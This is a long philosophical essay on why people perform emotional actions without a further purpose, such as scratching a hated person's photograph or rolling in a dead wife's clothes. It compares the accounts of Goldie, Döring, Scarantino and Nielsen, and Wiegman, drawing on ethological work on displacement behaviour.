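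A genuine expression of emotion is never a means to a further end. Some genuine expressions are actions, such as scratching the photograph, and Goldie thinks that a belief and a desire can explain these too. But the desire has to be to scratch the photograph, not for something that scratching it will bring about. Other expressions, such as blushing, aren't actions. They involve no belief, and involve a desire only in what Goldie calls an "honorific" sense.

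We can say if we like that a man trembling with fear wants to tremble, but this is a desire in name only. It doesn't combine with a belief about how to tremble, and if somebody held his hands still, he wouldn't look for another way to tremble.

The claim that no genuine expression is a means to an end is partly a decision about what to count as genuine. Suppose an angry woman smashes plates because her therapist has told her that it will calm her down. Goldie would classify this as a reasoned action, not a genuine expression, so it isn't a counterexample. Hursthouse's arguments against explaining outbursts by a desire for relief, if they work, suggest that many outbursts are not like hers.

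Actions with mixed motives are harder to classify. A man may slam a door both because he is furious and so that his wife will hear it. Perhaps he slams the door as an expression of anger and slams it that loudly in order to be heard. The same movement would then be a genuine expression under one description and a reasoned action under another. Goldie would need to allow something like this, since most people who lose their temper in front of others care at least somewhat about the effect.

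Another of Goldie's examples, again from Sheredos, seems hard to classify. A person crossing the road, lost in thought, suddenly sees a bus coming and throws himself out of its way. Goldie describes the response as "immediate and unreflective" and thinks that beliefs and desires "come too late" to cause it. As Sheredos reads him, any desire we attribute to the person afterwards is again honorific, so the leap isn't a reasoned action. But it doesn't look like an expression with no further end either, because it has an obvious goal and is more flexible than a reflex. Someone with a wall on his right, for example, will jump to the left. Goldie explains the leap by saying that the person is in the grip of fear. Sheredos thinks this treats the emotion as a black box, with fear going in and avoidance coming out.

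Goldie says there is no precise line between expressions that are actions and those that are not, and he ends the paper by speculating about borderline cases such as jumping for joy. This case is hard to classify because a supporter may be in the air before she knows it when her team scores, yet she would have stayed in her seat if a baby had been asleep on her lap. *Emotion and other minds* describes a similar middle region, which includes cowering in fear, shaking a fist and thumping a table. Sweating and the secretion of adrenalin fall on one side of it, and breathing deeply to calm down or writing a letter of complaint on the other. Cowering seems much closer to sweating than thumping a table does, so we shouldn't expect a single explanation to fit everything in the middle.

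### Desires that only the emotion explains

Goldie needs some way of saying why hatred makes sense of wanting to scratch out Joan's eyes but not of wanting to scratch her photograph. For this he introduces the notion of a primitively intelligible desire, which is a desire that nothing explains except the emotion of which it is a part. (The version that Sheredos reports from the book is slightly weaker, and requires only that nothing else explain the desire better.)

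For example, Jane hit Jim because she wanted to get back at him, and she wanted to get back at him because she was angry with him. The explanation ends there. Anyone who asked why an angry person would want revenge would seem not to know what anger is. Goldie says that the desire for revenge is "just the sort of desire which angry people paradigmatically have".

The desire to scratch the photograph fails this test because, even if we know that Jane hates Joan, we can still sensibly ask why she wants to damage a piece of paper. The desire to scratch out Joan's eyes passes. Though horrible, it isn't puzzling in someone who hates her, and we don't expect Jane to have a further reason for it.

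Sheredos complains that Goldie says little else about primitive intelligibility, although his theory relies on it heavily. The word "paradigmatically" is a weak point. If it only means that angry people often have the desire, then Smith can say the same of many desires that Goldie finds puzzling. Widowers, for example, often want to hold their late wives' clothes, so if frequency is the test, that desire needs no wish to explain it.

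A better test, offered here on Goldie's behalf, is whether the desire is directed at the same object as the emotion. Jane's hatred and her desire to scratch out Joan's eyes are both directed at Joan. Her desire to scratch the photograph is directed at the photograph, and we need to know how the photograph is related to Joan before we understand it. This would explain why a desire to hold someone's clothes can need further explanation even if it is very common. Sheredos suggests a different repair, that an emotion already represents both how things are and how to deal with them. Anger would then present Jim as offensive and as someone to get back at, which would explain why angry people want revenge.

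Goldie also thinks that a desire that is part of an emotion differs from an ordinary desire with the same object. He imagines Irene, an "icy-cool ice-scientist" who can tell at a glance where a frozen pond is dangerous but has never felt fear. After she falls on the ice and feels afraid for the first time, she thinks about the danger in a new way, and her desire to avoid the ice is now a desire "with feeling". Goldie concludes that an action done out of emotion is not just the corresponding unemotional action with a feeling added.

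This gives Goldie an answer of sorts to the problem of the unemotional twin, since he can deny that the twin has the same desire. Scarantino and Nielsen regard special emotional desires as ad hoc, because positing them builds the distinctive features of emotional action into the desire without explaining them. Even if we accept such desires, the desire to scratch the photograph isn't one of them, since by Goldie's own test it is not part of Jane's hatred. It could get its emotional character only from her desire about Joan.

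### From hatred to the photograph

Goldie uses a wish to connect the desire about Joan with the photograph. Scarantino and Nielsen quote his definition of wishing for something as desiring it and imagining the desire being satisfied, or at least being disposed to imagine this. A wish in this sense needn't be faint or idle, because the imagining is what makes a desire a wish.

1. Jane hates Joan.
2. As part of her hatred, she wants to hurt Joan, and in particular to scratch out her eyes. This desire is primitively intelligible.
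3. She doesn't try to satisfy it. Bennett (2021), in *How and why to express the emotions*, quotes Goldie on the "civilizing restraints" that hold her back, by which he means ethical restraints, perhaps, or knowledge of the force of the law.
4. She goes on wanting to scratch out Joan's eyes, and she imagines doing it or is disposed to imagine it. So she wishes to do it, in Goldie's sense.
5. She scratches the eyes out of the photograph, which represents Joan. The action expresses the wish.

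This explains a detail that the other accounts left unexplained or had to explain by Jane's past. Jane attacks the eyes because she wishes to scratch out Joan's eyes. If she had wished to strangle Joan, we might have expected her to wring something instead.

Because Goldie appeals to a wish, he also doesn't have to attribute to Jane the "absurd" belief about the photograph that Hursthouse thought she would need. Jane can imagine scratching Joan while looking at her picture without making any mistake about where Joan is, since people often imagine things they know to be false.

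However, Goldie's description of the third step seems to conflict with his claim that genuine expressions have no further end. He says that the restraints lead Jane "to resort to an expressive action". People usually resort to something when they can't get what they want and hope that it will do instead. If Jane turns to the photograph as a substitute that will give her part of what she wanted, she seems to be using it as a means. To keep his claim, Goldie has to say that the restraints explain why her hatred comes out in this way, and that she doesn't choose the photograph for what it will do for her.

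### Photographs, cushions and clothes

In the passage that Bennett quotes, Goldie says there is often "some symbolic match or correspondence" between the object of an emotion and the object of its expression. The obvious relation is representation, and he mentions a photo, a wax effigy and a cushion. He then draws an analogy with two figures of speech, synecdoche and metonymy. In synecdoche, a part stands for a whole or a whole for a part, as when a captain calls for "all hands". In metonymy, a thing stands for something associated with it, as when journalists write that Downing Street has denied a story.

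Burning a lock of a former lover's hair would be an example of a part standing for a whole, since the hair was once part of him but doesn't look like him. Tearing up an entire class photograph because of one face in it would be a case of a whole standing for a part. The best example of association is Hursthouse's widower with his dead wife's clothes. She wore them, but they aren't a picture of her or a part of her.

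A wish seems to explain the widower's action at least as well as it explains Jane's. He wants to hold his wife, a desire that is primitively intelligible in a grieving man. He imagines holding her as he puts his arms around the clothes she used to wear. This explanation is more satisfying than Smith's general appeal to what grief disposes people to want. It also explains why a pile of new dresses in her size wouldn't be an adequate substitute.

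The cushion is more awkward. A photograph of Joan represents her whatever Jane happens to be thinking, but a cushion represents nobody in particular until someone treats it as a stand-in. If a cushion can stand for Joan in this way, then so can a table, a door or a filing cabinet. Whether a particular blow is symbolic will depend on what the person has in mind, and since Goldie's definition only requires her to be disposed to imagine something, she may not have had anything in mind at the time. It could be very hard to tell a man who is punching his boss in the form of a cushion from a man who is just punching a cushion. (Psychologists have tried to measure whether the choice of target makes a difference, in experiments with photographs and dolls.)

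Sabine Döring raised a different difficulty about the symbolism, which Bennett also reports. Goldie treats scratching out Joan's real eyes as the literal action and scratching the photograph as a symbol of it. Döring replies that scratching out a hated person's eyes is already symbolic, because it belongs to a culturally established construction of femininity. On her view, Jane would still have been symbolizing her hatred if she had attacked the real Joan.

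If Döring is right, the desire to scratch out Joan's eyes may not be primitively intelligible. We would have to mention Jane's culture, as well as her hatred, to explain why she wants to scratch rather than punch, and why she wants to attack the eyes. Goldie could fall back on a less specific desire and say that hatred by itself explains why Jane wants to hurt Joan, while Jane's upbringing explains the form this desire takes. This seems sensible, and it leaves the wish more or less intact, because Jane can still imagine scratching out Joan's eyes wherever she got the idea. But the desire that the wish contains would then need two explanations, and Goldie introduced primitively intelligible desires because they need only one.

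### Kicking a table

Many of the actions on Hursthouse's list have no symbolic target. When someone who has just lost an argument kicks a table, the table doesn't normally represent the opponent, and it isn't part of them or connected with them. According to Scarantino and Nielsen, Goldie acknowledges that in such cases "the explanation is more likely to be along Hursthouse's lines", that is, the person was simply in the grip of the emotion.

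Kicking a table in anger is ordinarily called "venting", and on Goldie's account all expressive actions without a symbolic target are venting. By venting, Goldie must mean something that anger leads a person to do, whether or not it brings relief and without doing it for the relief. If someone kicked the table in order to feel better, the kick would be a means to an end and so not a genuine expression. But on this reading, "he was venting his anger" adds little to "he was angry and kicked the table". Scarantino and Nielsen instead treat at least some of these kicks as displaced actions that began as an attack on something else.

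Cases without a symbol do not necessarily count against Goldie's appeal to a wish. When a parent ruffles a child's hair, the action needs no symbol to explain it, because the desire to touch a child one is fond of already seems primitively intelligible. Goldie could extend his view to say that we need the wish only when someone acts on an object other than the one her emotion is about.

Goldie could perhaps treat the kick in the same way, if angry people have a primitively intelligible desire to hit something, no matter what. The man's anger would then explain his desire to kick the table as directly as affection explains the parent's desire to touch the child, and Goldie could keep his belief–desire explanation. But Jane could have this desire too. If anger or hatred can produce a desire to attack whatever is at hand, we need the wish only to explain why she chose the photograph and aimed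 at the eyes. That is still worth explaining, but it is a smaller gap in Smith's account than the one Goldie thought he saw.

A broken-down car is an odd case because the driver kicks the thing he is angry with, so there is no substitution. Yet he can't hurt the car as he could hurt a person who had let him down, and if he wishes to hurt it, he must be imagining that it could feel the kick. Some people do swear at their cars in terms that suggest this. Goldie would have to say that the others are simply in the grip of anger, as he says in the table case.

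### Imagining without doing anything

Kovach and De Lancey objected that a wish doesn't explain why Jane acts at all, because "not all imaginings are cases of active pretending". Jane could lie on the sofa and vividly imagine scratching out Joan's eyes without touching the photograph. She would have the same hatred, restraints and wish, so none of these can explain why she attacks the photograph instead of just imagining.

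Scarantino and Nielsen conclude that Jane's wish would have to cause a further desire to scratch the photograph, which means she has Smith's pair of a desire and a belief after all. Goldie could accept that, since he never denied that Jane has the pair. He objected that the origin of the desire was left unexplained, and the wish is supposed to explain it.

He could also say that an explanation doesn't have to guarantee what it explains. Thirst explains why a man drinks a glass of water, although thirsty people sometimes sit through a meeting without drinking. But we know how the man's thirst and his drinking are connected, because he believes that water will quench his thirst. Jane doesn't believe that scratching the photograph will satisfy her desire to scratch out Joan's eyes. So her wish and her action must be linked in some other way, which Goldie doesn't explain.

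We could again supply the link for Goldie, by treating the scratching as part of the imagining. A child who gallops around the garden on a broomstick imagines riding a horse by galloping, rather than imagining it first and then looking for a way to act on the thought. Jane may similarly be imagining her attack on Joan by scratching the photograph. This has the advantage that her action needs no further end. If she were scratching the photograph to make a daydream more vivid, it would be a reasoned action.

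The comparison is imperfect, because children at play usually know that they are pretending and can say what the broomstick is meant to be, whereas Jane is furious and might be surprised to hear that she was pretending. Goldie can reply that Jane only has to be disposed to imagine scratching Joan, so she needn't notice any imagining. But if she isn't imagining anything, the scratching can't be part of her imagining, and we still need to explain how a mere disposition to imagine something moved her hands. The suggestion therefore works best for people who have the other person vividly in mind, as a fair number of people who attack photographs probably do.

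### How much Goldie concedes to Hursthouse

Goldie set out to resist what he calls Hursthouse's "revisionary view" that some intentional actions cannot be explained by a belief and a desire. Scarantino and Nielsen think that he ends up largely confirming it. Like Döring before them, they read his remark about tables as an admission that some intentional actions have no belief–desire explanation. They also point out that Goldie thinks even actions with a symbolic target "cannot adequately be explained in this way". He says that a belief and a desire can explain these actions, but that we also have to mention the emotion and the wish.

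The second point seems weaker. According to Goldie, Jane still has a belief–desire pair, so she isn't the counterexample Hursthouse needs. Smith also had to add grief to his pair, so if that counts as a concession, he made it too.

The remark about tables is more serious. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, where Goldie says, without exceptions, that a belief and a desire can explain those expressions which are actions. One of at least two ways he could make it consistent is to say that the man who kicks the table does have Smith's pair, and that being in the grip of anger takes the place of the wish in the deeper explanation. On this reading, he concedes to Hursthouse only that no wish or further purpose explains the kick, and rejects her claim that it lacks a belief–desire pair.

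Alternatively, he could deny that such kicks are fully actions and put them with jumping for joy on the borderline. This may be true of some kicks, but it is not very plausible for a man who picks out the table leg, takes a step back and avoids the cat. Goldie would also have to avoid saving his claim by reclassifying every awkward case as less than an action. The first reply is safer, but it shows how much he depends on Smith. Where there is no symbol, Goldie has only the bare pair and the emotion, which he found unsatisfactory in Jane's case.

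### What keeps Jane from Joan

According to Goldie, Jane attacks the photograph because civilised norms stop her from attacking Joan. But many other things could stop her. Joan may be miles away, surrounded by friends, or a much better fighter. Jane may be afraid of losing her job. In their general description of how people control anger, Scarantino and Nielsen mention whether its goal is achievable and whether it fits the person's other goals as well as her values. Someone whose boss has insulted her in a meeting may keep quiet to protect her career, even if she sees nothing morally wrong with cursing him.

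The limits of the norms are clearest in grief. The widower can't hold his wife because she is dead, not because a law or moral rule forbids it. If Goldie's account required a civilising restraint, it would fail for grief, a case that the wish otherwise fits very well.

Goldie could drop his emphasis on civilisation without losing anything essential. He introduces the restraints as what holds Jane back "on this occasion", and he says that the action takes a symbolic form "partly because" the literal one "is not a realistic option". An action can be unrealistic because it is wrong, illegal, dangerous or impossible. He also defines a wish only in terms of a desire and an imagining, so the definition applies whatever keeps the desire from being satisfied.

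It is less clear that anything has to prevent the literal action. Suppose it turns out to be a realistic option for Jane, who meets Joan in the street and scratches her eyes out, as she had always wanted to. She then goes home and scratches the eyes out of the photograph too. Goldie might say that she still wants to do it again, or to do something worse, and that this time something restrains her. But we would have to learn that from Jane, and she might tell us that she had no wish to go near Joan again and still couldn't stand to see Joan's face on the wall.

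## Feelings and action tendencies as direct causes

Sabine Döring thinks that Jane can attack the photograph without a wish or any other desire. In "Explaining Action by Emotion" (2003), she argues that an emotion can move a person directly because of how it feels. Scarantino and Nielsen agree that the emotion is enough, but they think it moves people because it is a readiness to act, which may or may not come with a feeling.

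### Döring on how emotions feel

For Döring, an emotion is a conscious state with both a content and an affect. The content presents something as good or bad in a particular way. If you are indignant about the harsh punishment of a toddler, the punishment seems unjust to you, much as a cat seems to be on the mat when you see it there. The affect is how the emotion feels. It distinguishes indignation from a cool judgement that the punishment is unjust, and Döring thinks it also gives the emotion its power to motivate people.

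She doesn't think desires are parts of emotions. A desire represents how the world is to be changed, but an emotion need not. A woman grieving for her mother can do nothing to make the death any less of a loss. People can also be proud of an achievement, or long for a former lover, without trying to bring anything about.

An emotion's content sometimes supplies an end. If you are afraid of someone who looks aggressive, you see her as dangerous. This gives you the end of avoiding danger, and running away is a means to it. When the content supplies no end, Döring holds that the affect moves the person anyway, and the result is an arational action. The widower can't undo his loss, but what he feels leads him to roll around in his wife's clothes. There may likewise be nothing Jane can do to make Joan seem less awful to her.

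This explains rather well why someone who runs away can say what she is trying to achieve and the widower can't, though strong feelings move them both. It is less convincing about Jane. Scarantino and Nielsen think hatred does have a goal, to hurt the person one hates. If so, we have to explain why Jane does something other than hurt the person she hates.

Their main objection is that feelings often don't move people to act. Someone sitting under a ceiling fan may feel the air going through her hair without wanting to do anything about it. Döring could answer that this isn't an emotional feeling, but then she would have to say what enables emotional feelings to move people, and she doesn't. Hursthouse said that Jane was in the grip of hatred, and Döring changes this to a feeling of hatred, but neither explains how that state moved Jane to act.

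The complaint is slightly harsh, since some feelings other than emotions do move people, as an itch makes people scratch, and we rarely ask why. But an itch has a location, and scratching relieves it. Nothing about how grief feels seems to favour rolling around in clothes over lying on the kitchen floor. Even if affect moves the widower to do something, we still don't know why he rolls around in the clothes.

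One way to fill the gap is to say that people act to change how they feel. Jesse Prinz (2004) proposed that an emotion includes a command amounting to "more of this" or "less of this", where "this" is the emotion itself. Scarantino objects that a frightened person could then obey the command by swallowing a pill that stops fear, or even by running towards the tiger to get it over with. Fear doesn't incline people to do either, because they want to get away from the tiger. The proposal fits grief even less well, since the widower would probably do better to leave the wardrobe shut if he were trying to feel less grief.

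Scarantino also argues that a feeling can't explain what is emotional about an action, because an unemotional twin could have the same felt impression of danger and still act calmly. This argument seems weaker, since Döring would say that anyone with that felt impression is afraid, and so isn't an unemotional twin. She has more trouble with unconscious emotions, because affect as she describes it is always conscious. But the existence of unconscious emotions is disputed, and Scarantino and Nielsen concede that a defender of affect could allow that some affect is unconscious.

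### From an insult to a letter of complaint

Scarantino's own account, the Motivational Theory of Emotions, identifies an emotion with a system for controlling action that gives some goals priority over others. It develops Nico Frijda's view that emotions are states of readiness to act. In one of Scarantino's examples, Stan's boss insults him at a board meeting.

An emotion normally begins with an appraisal. Stan takes the remark as an offence, and he might do so again if he remembered it next week. Some appraisals are automatic, such as the sense of threat from an object that suddenly looms. Others take a while, as when a pilot gathers from small signs that something is seriously wrong with the plane.

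The appraisal activates an action tendency, a state of readiness for one kind of action. Actions are of the same kind if they aim at the same result, which Scarantino calls the emotion's relational goal. In anger, the goal is to remove an obstacle that the person blames for being in the way. In fear, it is to be safe from something dangerous, and in shame, it is to hide a self that the person sees as flawed. These goals are very abstract, so different actions can serve the same one. Stan can pursue the goal of anger by shouting at his boss, slapping him or reporting him to somebody.

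Many action tendencies, such as scratching one's head while thinking hard, have nothing to do with emotion. According to Frijda, a tendency is emotional only if it has control precedence, which Scarantino divides into two parts. First, the tendency takes precedence over other things, so Stan loses track of the meeting and finds it hard to think about anything but the insult. Second, his body prepares to attack. Both the precedence and the bodily preparation come in degrees. Someone who is nervous about a possibly hostile audience has the same tendency to avoid danger as someone facing a tiger, but with less control precedence.

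While the tendency is active, Stan can still exercise what Scarantino and Nielsen call rational control, which has two phases:

- In the deliberative phase, he settles whether to pursue the goal of his anger at all, and if so, how, given his other goals and values.
- In the executive phase, he carries out what he has settled on. In their example, a man has decided to hit an opponent with a bottle from a nearby table. He must turn this plan into movements of his arm, follow the opponent as he dodges, and reconsider if the opponent produces a gun.

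Stan may then act on the spot. Or he may decide that his job matters more, and the tendency dies away, perhaps leaving his face flushed for a few minutes. He may also form an intention to write a letter of complaint the next day. Scarantino counts the letter as an emotional action if Stan formed the intention while he was angry, the letter serves the goal of his anger, and some of the anger remains when he writes it. Lying awake and imagining slapping his boss in front of everyone would be enough to sustain his anger.

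This differs from ordinary practical reasoning because Stan's goal came from his anger rather than from weighing up what he wanted. He also has to deliberate while the anger is already pushing him to act. This is how the theory explains the haste, neglected information and bodily changes that distinguish emotional actions from those of an unemotional twin. The stronger the tendency, the less control a person has over it, and someone recoiling from a looming car has none.

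Feelings still have a place in the theory. Stan will probably feel his attention narrowing and his heart speeding up, and Scarantino thinks that what he feels is the tendency taking control, but the tendency could take control without his feeling it. This helps answer one argument Scarantino rejects elsewhere, that emotions come too late to cause actions. A driver may start to feel afraid several seconds after swerving, so the feeling can't have made him swerve, but a readiness to avoid danger could have. Scarantino also rejects the argument that emotions can't cause actions because people often have an emotion and do nothing. If rational control can extinguish a tendency, we should expect this to happen fairly often.

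Scarantino and Nielsen say they need only two assumptions, rather than the whole theory, to explain Hursthouse's examples. The first is that an emotion includes or reliably causes a powerful action tendency, and the second is that the same tendency can lead to different actions. Döring could accept both if she said that affect produces the tendency.

### Whether an action tendency is just a desire

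A Humean may suspect that an action tendency is just a desire under another name. It is directed at a result and tends to persist until the person achieves it. It also seems to depend on beliefs. The man in the bar reaches for the bottle because he thinks a blow from it would hurt. If we call his tendency a desire to attack, we can explain his action with an ordinary belief–desire pair.

Scarantino and Nielsen would point out that the emotion gave him the goal and that it has control precedence. The first point doesn't help much, because thirst also comes without deliberation, and wanting a drink is clearly a desire. The second is more important, but Yip argues that Humeans can explain control precedence by saying that emotions change how strong people's desires are and what they attend to.

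Humeans hold that beliefs and desires are separate states, so a person could have either without the other. Scarantino, by contrast, thinks that fear is a single state that represents both a danger and the need to get to safety. It represents both because its function is to make creatures safe when there is danger, and it has that function because natural or cultural selection preserved it for doing this in the past. Fear without danger is therefore defective, even though the frightened person may be acting sensibly on what he believes.

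The choice between the two descriptions may not matter much for someone running from a tiger, but it matters more for Jane, because gouging the eyes out of a photograph doesn't hurt Joan. Smith can only attribute another desire to Jane, to do just what she is doing. Scarantino and Nielsen can say that her hatred still has its original goal and that something has diverted her from it.

### The six examples

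Scarantino and Nielsen apply this idea to the six examples they take from Hursthouse, but they don't think all six need the same explanation. They call an action instrumental if it serves the relational goal of the emotion, and displaced if it doesn't. The word "instrumental" usually implies that the person thinks of the action as a means, but they don't use it that way.

An instrumental action may serve the goal directly, as hitting someone in anger does, or by communicating something. If a man punches a hole in a wall in front of his opponent, the opponent may see how strong and aggressive he is and back off. The object of a displaced action may symbolise the object of the emotion, either in one of the ways Goldie described or simply because the person imagines it so. Someone can imagine that a stone on the path is her enemy and kick it, or caress a bar of soap as if it were her lover's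 hand. If the object has neither a symbolic nor an instrumental connection with the object of the emotion, the action is radically displaced. Examples include kicking a door, smoking out of anxiety and adjusting one's tie out of fear before an important job talk.

| Action | Emotion and its goal | Classification | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruffling someone's hair | Love: to be close to the person | Directly instrumental | Touching her is a way of being close to her |
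| Covering one's face in the dark | Shame: to hide a flawed self | Directly instrumental (a tentative suggestion) | Covering the face is a way of hiding, and the urge to hide persists in the dark |
| Jumping up and down | Joy: to engage with the world | Communicatively instrumental | Jumping shows other people that one is ready to interact |
| Gouging the eyes out of a photograph | Hatred: to hurt the person | Symbolically displaced | Jane's values rule out attacking Joan, and the photograph stands for her |
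| Rolling around in a dead wife's clothes | Love, as part of grief: to be close to her | Symbolically displaced | Her death makes closeness impossible, and the clothes stand for her |
| Kicking a door | Anger: to remove a blameworthy obstacle | Radically displaced | The person who gave offence is out of reach, and the door has nothing to do with him |

They consider this a simplification because one action can have several explanations. A man might punch a wall partly to look strong and partly to vent his anger, and someone else might kick a door that also stands for her boss.

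The widower's entry needs explaining because, on the Motivational Theory, grief is a tendency to withdraw from the world and not do things, so it should keep him from acting. Scarantino and Nielsen answer that what we ordinarily call grief is a long experience that includes many shorter emotions, such as sadness, guilt, anger, and perhaps affection and even amusement. They think the widower acts out of affection. This is plausible, and it means that "he did it out of grief" is an incomplete explanation.

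Jumping for joy is harder to explain. Frijda says that joyful people draw others into an interaction, which fits a crowd at a football match. But people also jump around an empty kitchen after opening a letter, knowing that they aren't communicating with anybody. The best reply is probably that jumping belongs to joy because it has often brought people together, and that the tendency persists when nobody else is there. This history would then explain why joyful people jump, without implying that the person in the kitchen has a purpose. So jumping for joy can be instrumental in Scarantino and Nielsen's sense and still be done for no reason in Hursthouse's sense.

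### Sticklebacks and an angry lioness

The idea of displacement comes from the study of animal behaviour. Kovach and De Lancey were the first to apply it to Jane, comparing her to a lioness that attacks a tree trunk after her cub has bitten her. The cub provokes an aggressive response, but the lioness directs it at the tree.

Tinbergen and Kortlandt introduced the notion of displacement activity around 1940 for behaviour that seems out of context. Fighting cocks suddenly peck at the ground as if feeding. Some birds start to preen when something interrupts their mating. A male stickleback, a small territorial fish, starts to dig when he meets another male at the border between their territories.

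Such behaviour occurs in two situations. In a conflict, the animal has two or more motivations that it can't act on together. The stickleback at the border is ready both to attack the other male and to flee. In thwarting, the animal has one motivation, but something stops it from completing the behaviour. If a female doesn't respond enough for mating to go ahead, the male makes the movements he would use to ventilate a nest. In both situations, something has activated a particular response and something else is blocking it.

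Scarantino and Nielsen find both conflict and thwarting in human life. If a mugger stops you in an alley while you are on a date, you may be angry enough to fight and frightened enough to run. Jane is also in conflict, though her hatred conflicts with her values rather than with another emotion. The widower's love is thwarted because his wife is dead. A man who kicks a door after an upsetting call from his boss is thwarted too, because he can't attack the boss over the phone.

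This account improves on Goldie's. He explained symbolic actions by a wish and the others as "venting", so Jane and the man kicking the door seemed to have little in common. If both actions begin with a blocked tendency, they differ mainly in whether the substitute has a meaning.

The animal comparisons, however, don't fit the classification neatly. Scarantino and Nielsen compare kicking a door to the stickleback's nest-ventilating, as an action completely unrelated to the emotion's goal. But kicking is a way of attacking, so the man has kept the kind of action that goes with anger and changed only its target, as the lioness did. The stickleback makes movements that don't belong to mating at all, so he is more like the nervous speaker adjusting his tie. A more accurate classification would separate a change of target from a change of activity. Jane, the lioness and the man kicking the door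 have all changed their target, but only Jane's new target symbolises the old one.

It is also unclear what causes displaced behaviour, even in animals. Scarantino and Nielsen mention three models and leave ethologists to choose between them:

- *Overflow.* Tinbergen thought that a motivation builds up energy. If the energy can't be released in the usual way, it "sparks over" into some other behaviour.
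- *Disinhibition.* Andrew proposed in 1956 that two conflicting motivations inhibit each other. They then no longer hold back a third, which produces the displaced behaviour.
- *Anxiety.* Maestripieri and colleagues suggested in 1992 that conflict and thwarting make the animal anxious, and that the anxiety causes the behaviour.

Which model we choose affects how we explain a person's action. On the overflow model, anger powers the man's kick, so we can rightly say that he kicked the door out of anger. On the anxiety model, he kicked it out of anxiety caused by not being able to express his anger. That explanation seems natural for the speaker with the tie but rather odd for the man with the door. The disinhibition model suits the speaker best, since he may want both to give the talk and to leave the building, and while these motivations block each other, his habit of tidying himself takes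 over. But as stated, the model requires two conflicting motivations, and the man with the door may have only one. None of the models explains why he kicks the door rather than tidying his desk. To explain that, we need to add that anger has prepared him to attack.

### Ruffling hair to be close to someone

According to Scarantino and Nielsen, the goal of love is to be near the person one loves, and ruffling her hair is a way of being physically near her. They think people typically ruffle a loved one's hair to achieve this nearness, not for pleasure or to express their love. If they are right, this example of Hursthouse's is no more puzzling than running away from a bull.

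But a father may ruffle his daughter's hair as he passes the breakfast table on his way to work, without slowing down. If he wanted closeness, he could sit with her for a minute. Instead, he is about to get further away from her. Another parent may ruffle her son's hair after he has been on her lap for half an hour, when she is already as close to him as she can reasonably get.

Scarantino and Nielsen could reply that closeness is an abstract goal that people can pursue in many small ways, such as a passing touch. This seems right, and it explains why the father touches his daughter instead of saluting her, but not why he messes up her hair when a hand on the shoulder would bring him just as close. We may have to add that ruffling hair is a customary way of being affectionate with children, or agree with Bennett that the father does it in some sense for its own sake because it expresses his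 affection.

Closeness may be the goal of the father's love without being his own goal. If he agreed that he had ruffled her hair in order to feel close to her, he would be saying what he saw as good about the action, and it would not be arational by Hursthouse's test. Scarantino and Nielsen are happy with this result. They think the word "arational" is misleading because people do these things for reasons, which they take to include pursuing an emotion's goal and simply venting. But they have mainly shown that love has the goal of closeness. The father might well say that he wasn't after anything, and the theory doesn't prove him wrong.

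### Covering one's face in the dark

Shame makes people want to hide, but someone who covers her face in the dark is already as hidden as she can be. Scarantino and Nielsen offer two explanations. The urge to hide may persist after its goal has been met, as with the man who kept shooting the dead dog. Or shame may distort her thinking so that she doesn't realise the darkness hides her.

The comparison with the dog isn't quite right. The man started shooting while the dog was alive and then failed to stop. The woman may not cover her face until she is lying in bed at night and remembers what she said at a party, when the gesture can no longer achieve anything. She probably isn't confused about this, either. If somebody asked whether anyone could see her, she would say no and probably keep her face covered.

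Scarantino and Nielsen also describe covering one's face as removing the world from sight. But the goal of shame is to hide oneself, and blocking one's view of other people does not hide one from them.

Their theory can explain the case better by treating it as displaced. The woman wants to hide her flaw from the people who were at the party. Darkness can't hide it from them, because they have already seen it and will remember it tomorrow. Since her tendency to hide is thwarted, she makes a gesture that has stood for hiding since she was a child. If this is right, covering one's face in the dark has more in common with rolling around in a dead wife's clothes than with running away. This explanation also accounts for why she covers her face when she remembers the remark and not whenever she is in the dark.

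### Wiegman on acting without a goal

On Scarantino and Nielsen's theory, the man with the bottle is clearly acting, since he decides what to do and guides his arm while doing it. It is less clear whether the man kicking the door is acting too. If the kick just "sparks over" when he can't act on his anger at his boss, it seems to be something his anger caused rather than something he did.

Wiegman (2020) offers a way to count the kick as the agent's own. He agrees with Scarantino and Nielsen that an emotion produces an action tendency, but he thinks people can act on that tendency without having a goal. To show this, he first has to say what a goal is, because we can easily attribute one to almost anything, as when we say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at twenty degrees.

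Wiegman takes his account of goals from what Smith says about desires. If I have the goal of drinking a cold beer, it determines which actions I select, so I go to the fridge if I think there is beer in it and to the shop if I don't. It also determines when I have succeeded, so once I have drunk the beer I should normally stop looking for one. The same representation has to meet both requirements. A thermostat doesn't meet the first because it has no information that heating will bring the room closer to the right temperature. Its designer relied on that fact, but the thermostat only turns on the heating when the room is cold.

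Wiegman suggests that some emotions are built in a similar way. One mechanism detects that something is wrong and another produces a tendency to act, but the two needn't share information. He thinks anger may have evolved to make other people take one's interests more seriously. If a neighbour lets his dog foul your lawn and leaves the mess, he shows that he gives your interests little weight, and an apology would help because it shows that he now gives them more. But anger produces only a tendency to move against somebody or something that seems to be in the way. Natural selection could have favoured this tendency because confronting people often changes how they treat you, whether or not the angry person understands this.

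If anger's action tendency can target something other than what triggered the anger, people will sometimes attack the wrong thing. Wiegman's literary example is Farrington, a character in James Joyce's *Dubliners* who has humiliated himself at work, pawned his watch and twice lost a trial of strength to a younger man. He comes home and beats his son for letting the fire go out, though hurting the boy won't restore anything Farrington has lost.

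Wiegman also relies on experiments in which psychologists make some participants angry with hard anagrams, jarring music and an irritable experimenter. An assistant who had no part in this then makes reading mistakes and politely tells some of the participants that they did worse than average. The participants rate the assistant, believing that their rating will affect the assistant's chances of an internship. Only those who experienced both the provocation and the assistant's mistakes rate the assistant harshly. Wiegman argues that a desire to regain lost status doesn't explain this pattern, because if the provocation had given people that desire, they should have been harsh even when the assistant made no mistakes.

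A Humean can answer that the angry participants acquired a narrower desire, to hurt whoever annoyed them next. Wiegman considers a reply of this sort, that the tendency to move against someone is itself the person's goal. He admits that some evidence supports it. In other experiments, angry participants hurt people by whatever means the psychologist provides, including unpleasantly hot sauce and blasts of noise, so they must have some idea of what these things will do.

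Wiegman answers by comparing the tendency to the steps of an aimless walk. A walker puts each foot in a definite place, and may head for a particular tree, without having a destination. Similarly, an angry man can choose a target and aim his blow without any idea what the blow is for. Something like an apology from the right person would end his anger, but it doesn't guide his choice of target. People can acquire a goal if they notice both what they are inclined to do in anger and what would settle the anger. Stan, for example, might realise that he is about to shout at his children when what he wants is an apology from his boss. Wiegman thinks this takes practical wisdom, which many people lack when they are angry.

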